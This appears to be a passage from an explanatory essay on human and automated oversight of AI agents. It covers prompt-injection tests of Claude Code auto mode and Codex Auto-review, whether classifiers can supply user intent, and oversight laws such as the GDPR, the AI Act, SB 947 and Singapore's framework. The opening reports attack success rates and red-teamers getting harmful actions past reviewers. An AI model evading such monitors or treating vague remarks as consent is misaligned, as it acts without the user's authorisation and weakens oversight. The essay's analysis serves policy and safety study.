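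Anthropic also commissioned a company, Trajectory Labs, to test auto mode against hostile instructions. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test provides little evidence of what the classifier adds.

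The Codex results are more informative about a reviewer's effect. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Some of that improvement may come from the sandbox, which full access removes. OpenAI has released a new version of Auto-review since the test. Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, have got harmful actions past both companies' reviewers. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes one outside researcher's successes against auto mode in a small number of runs.

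### Can only people supply intent?

Wang and colleagues argue that an automated reviewer can't replace the user, because only the user knows what she wants. They give five reasons:

- Requests are imprecise. "Fix this bug" doesn't say which files the agent may change.
- Some of the missing information exists only in the user's mind, so even a perfect model couldn't infer it.
- Hostile text that misleads the agent may also mislead a reviewer built on a similar model.
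- A rule such as "only read files in this folder" states the user's intent directly, so no model has to guess it.
- Companies rely on human decisions in practice. In April 2026, none of the 21 systems in the survey automatically checked actions against the user's intent.

They expect better models to make fewer mistakes, but argue that missing information and shared weaknesses will remain.

The claim about the 21 systems is hard to reconcile with auto mode. Claude Code was one of those systems, and in March Anthropic had described a classifier that checks actions against the user's request. Wang and colleagues describe this type of check as a second model that compares a proposed action with the original request, which closely matches auto mode. OpenAI released Auto-review later in April. Now that auto mode is the default in Claude Code, industry practice supports Wang and colleagues' position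 much less than the survey suggests.

Their point about missing information is stronger, but it shows that intent has to come from the user, not that she must check every action. She expresses much of her intent in her instructions, and software can compare each action with them. Approval isn't always a reliable sign of intent, since a tired user may approve an action only so that the agent gets on with its work.

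An automated reviewer can also treat a missing authorisation as a reason to block the action, rather than guess what the user would have said, and the agent can then ask her. Auto mode works roughly this way, but its classifier sometimes mistakes a vague remark for consent. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so the agent may settle for a different result when a short question would have got the user what she wanted.

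Not every person can supply the missing intent either. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three volunteers judged whether 106 changes proposed in simulated office tasks were authorised. They reached no majority for yes or no on 28 of them. The volunteers hadn't given the instructions, so they had to infer what the user wanted, just as a classifier does. A contractor who reviews the email to the auditor would have the same difficulty.

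## When must a person decide, whatever the error rates?

Suppose a delivery company uses an agent to enforce its attendance rules. The agent reads shift records and proposes dismissals, and an automated reviewer checks each proposal against the rules and the evidence. Of 1,000 workers dismissed this way, 20 had not broken the rules. Managers judging the same files would have made 50 mistakes. If only error rates mattered, the company should leave the managers out of these decisions.

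A person might still have to decide because the law requires it, because someone must answer for the decision, or because the worker has a claim to be heard by another person. In *Better together*, Corrêa similarly separates the claim that human oversight reduces errors from the claim that it makes someone accountable. Most agent actions raise none of these issues. For example, data protection law limits what the finance manager may send to the auditor, but no customer needs a hearing before the email is sent.

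### What the law requires

A legal duty applies however accurate the software is. The delivery company couldn't defend a breach by showing that its managers make more mistakes than the software, although it could use that evidence to argue for a different law. The company can also use both checks, so that a manager sees only the proposals that the automated reviewer has passed.

The main texts are the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and AI Act, a Californian bill called SB 947, and a framework from Singapore:

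| Text | What it asks for | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human involvement in decisions that seriously affect someone, with exceptions | Yes, since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People who can effectively oversee high-risk systems | Yes, but only from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| SB 947 | Human review of some dismissals and disciplinary decisions | From July 2027, if the governor signs it |
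| Singapore's framework | Human approval of high-stakes and irreversible actions | No |

#### The GDPR's rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A dismissal has a legal effect because it ends a contract, while an agent's choice of delivery route normally has neither kind of effect.

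The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on her explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

A company can't avoid Article 22 by having someone just click "approve". According to 2018 guidelines from European data protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A manager who confirms 300 proposed dismissals in a four-hour afternoon spends an average of 48 seconds on each, which is too little time to do that.

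Courts have looked past formal sign-offs too. In 2023 Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that employees had reviewed its decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts over alleged fraud, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself be a solely automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An agent that only recommends a dismissal could fall under Article 22 for the same reason.

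#### Oversight under the AI Act

While the GDPR's rule concerns decisions, the AI Act regulates the systems behind them. The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the current text on human oversight. The provider of a high-risk system has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

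- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The duty on automation bias is weak because a provider could arguably meet it with a warning in the manual, even if the warning doesn't change how reviewers behave.

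Companies that use these systems also have duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months.

Article 14 requires a person to approve each action only for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. If a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans, the staff may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, justifies this by the serious consequences of a wrong match.

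However, EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A wrong match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the protection may be missing where a mistake does the most damage.

#### Which agents fall under the AI Act, and when

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

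Annex III covers specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The delivery company's agent would count as high-risk because it helps decide who keeps a job. An agent that ranks job applicants or decides who receives public benefits would also count. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page lists decisions about public benefits as an example. An agent that repairs software or emails reports to an auditor normally wouldn't count as high-risk.

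Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a company would not avoid these duties by adding a human reviewer or dividing the work among several agents. Adding a reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category, because the classification depends on what the system is for. Human involvement can only help to show that the system's task is minor enough to be exempt, for example because it merely prepares a decision, and this exemption is unavailable if the system profiles people. If one agent collects attendance records, another scores the workers and a third drafts dismissal letters, the Commission would treat them as a single system.

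General-purpose agents are harder to classify because a customer can use the same product to sort invoices or job applications. The law firm Hogan Lovells warns that such a product may count as high-risk unless its documentation consistently excludes high-risk uses.

A system already on the market before the relevant date falls under these duties only if its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A dismissal agent launched in November 2027 could therefore run for years without meeting Article 14. Developers often replace the model behind an agent within months, so how long an agent stays exempt will depend largely on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

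#### California and Singapore

California's legislature passed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", at the end of its 2026 session. The bill would bar employers from relying solely on an AI system to fire or discipline workers, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026). It was awaiting Governor Gavin Newsom's signature when CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) appeared on 3 September. If he signed it, its requirements would take effect on 1 July 2027.

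The bill has separate rules for employers who rely primarily, but not solely, on software. *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026) reports that a person would have to review and corroborate the decision in these cases. Corroborating seems to require more than approving, because the manager would need some support for the dismissal besides the software's output. Workers could also find out that AI was involved and ask for the data. But an employer might avoid the review by arguing that the software was only one factor among several.

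Under the version of *SB 947* (2026) that the California Legislature analysed in May, the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor would enforce the rules, and violations could lead to penalties and civil actions.

Singapore's framework is guidance, which the government launched in January 2026. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), comes from the country's media and technology regulator. It recommends human approval for:

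- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare
- irreversible actions, such as payments, permanent deletions and sent messages
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- anything the user has asked to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

The email to the auditor would need approval under this framework because nobody can recall it, while the binding European rules on human oversight wouldn't require approval. To check that approval works, the IMDA framework also advises companies to make sure reviewers have the expertise to judge an agent's actions, and to monitor how often they override the agent and how quickly they respond. These are useful warning signs, although a low override rate is as ambiguous as the 97% approval rate in Claude Code. Its advice to show reviewers a risk or confidence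 score could encourage the overreliance the framework is meant to prevent.

### Someone who can answer for the decision

Nobody can discipline an automated reviewer or take it to court, so if it wrongly dismisses 20 workers, someone at the company has to explain what went wrong, compensate the workers and correct the rules.

This person doesn't need to have approved each dismissal. The director who introduced the agent can answer for its error rate, and a court can hold the company liable. IMDA spreads responsibility in a similar way. Senior managers define what agents may be used for, product teams test and monitor them, and users follow the company's policies. Since the automated reviewer makes fewer mistakes than the managers, a director who is accountable for those mistakes might have good reason to choose it.

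However, the director can only explain the system as a whole. She can tell a worker that 98% of the dismissals were correct, but not why his was correct. That may be enough when the rule is clear and the facts are certain, such as when the company blocks a login after three wrong passwords, but not when the decision involves judgement. Suppose a worker was late three times in the month after his father's death. Reasonable people disagree about whether that is misconduct, so whoever dismisses him should have considered his case and be able to defend the reasons.

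Answerability is therefore a good reason to put a named person in charge of every agent, but it justifies requiring human approval for individual actions only when those actions require such a judgement.

### The affected person's claim to be heard

A worker may also want to explain himself to someone who can make an exception. Even if the automated reviewer applied the attendance rules correctly, the worker may have a good reason why the company shouldn't apply them to him.

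It is less obvious that the listener has to be human. A language model could read a long letter at any hour and might be more patient than a busy manager. One answer is that respect for a person requires that he be heard by someone who understands what losing a job means. People who care more about the outcome than the hearing may find this unconvincing, especially if human decisions lead to 30 more mistakes per 1,000 cases.

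The company can often avoid this trade-off by offering a hearing to workers who ask for one. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 dismissed workers contest the decision, including all 20 whom the software wrongly dismissed. If managers get 5% of these cases wrong, they leave one wrongful dismissal in place and wrongly reinstate four workers. That makes five mistakes, compared with 20 for the software alone and 50 for the managers alone. This works well because workers often know when something is wrong with their case.

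Contested cases are probably harder than average. If managers got 20% of them wrong, the total number of errors would again be 20, but only four of these would be wrongful dismissals. The benefit also shrinks if people don't complain. Some may not know that software was involved, which is why the AI Act's duty to tell people when high-risk systems are used in decisions about them matters.

A later hearing works only if the harm can still be repaired. A company can reinstate a driver and pay his lost wages. But if an agent stops a family's housing benefit and they lose their home before their hearing, a successful appeal comes too late. In such cases, the hearing has to come before the decision takes effect.

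### Rubber stamps and scapegoats

Requiring human oversight can also make matters worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. The policies then make flawed systems look acceptable, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person in the loop.

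Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and the system's reputation stays intact.

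A fatal accident in Arizona in 2018 shows how this can happen. One of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. But federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture and its poor supervision of its drivers.

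A contractor who approves an agent's actions could end up in the same position. If she lets the email with the bank details through after a hundred harmless requests, the log shows that she approved it and when, but it may not show that she had ten seconds to decide and couldn't open the attachment. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, how closely a person followed the instructions for using an AI system will matter if the system causes harm.

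The usual reply is that the law can require reviewers to have authority, time and information, as well as requiring their signature. The AI Act already does part of this by requiring that reviewers have the authority and training for the job and be able to stop the system. But it sets no minimum time per case and no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. The "necessary support" it requires could include enough time, although a company may read the phrase more narrowly.

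Real requirements would also take a lot of time to meet. If a proper review of a dismissal takes 20 minutes, the 300 proposals that a manager confirmed in one afternoon would take 100 hours. Some companies would then find that the agent saves them little, which is useful to know before they introduce it.

Regulators also need a way to check whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that the delivery company's managers have a stop button and have attended a course, while an experiment could measure how many unjustified dismissals the managers reject when testers plant them.

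If they rejected only one in seven, as people did with dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, the company shouldn't be able to cite their approval as a safeguard. It would have to give them fewer cases and better information, or stop using the agent for dismissals. Green's criticism applies fully wherever a failed test has no such consequence. To address Elish's criticism, liability should also depend on who had control, so that a manager who had 48 seconds and no access to the file isn't liable for a decision that the company effectively left to software.
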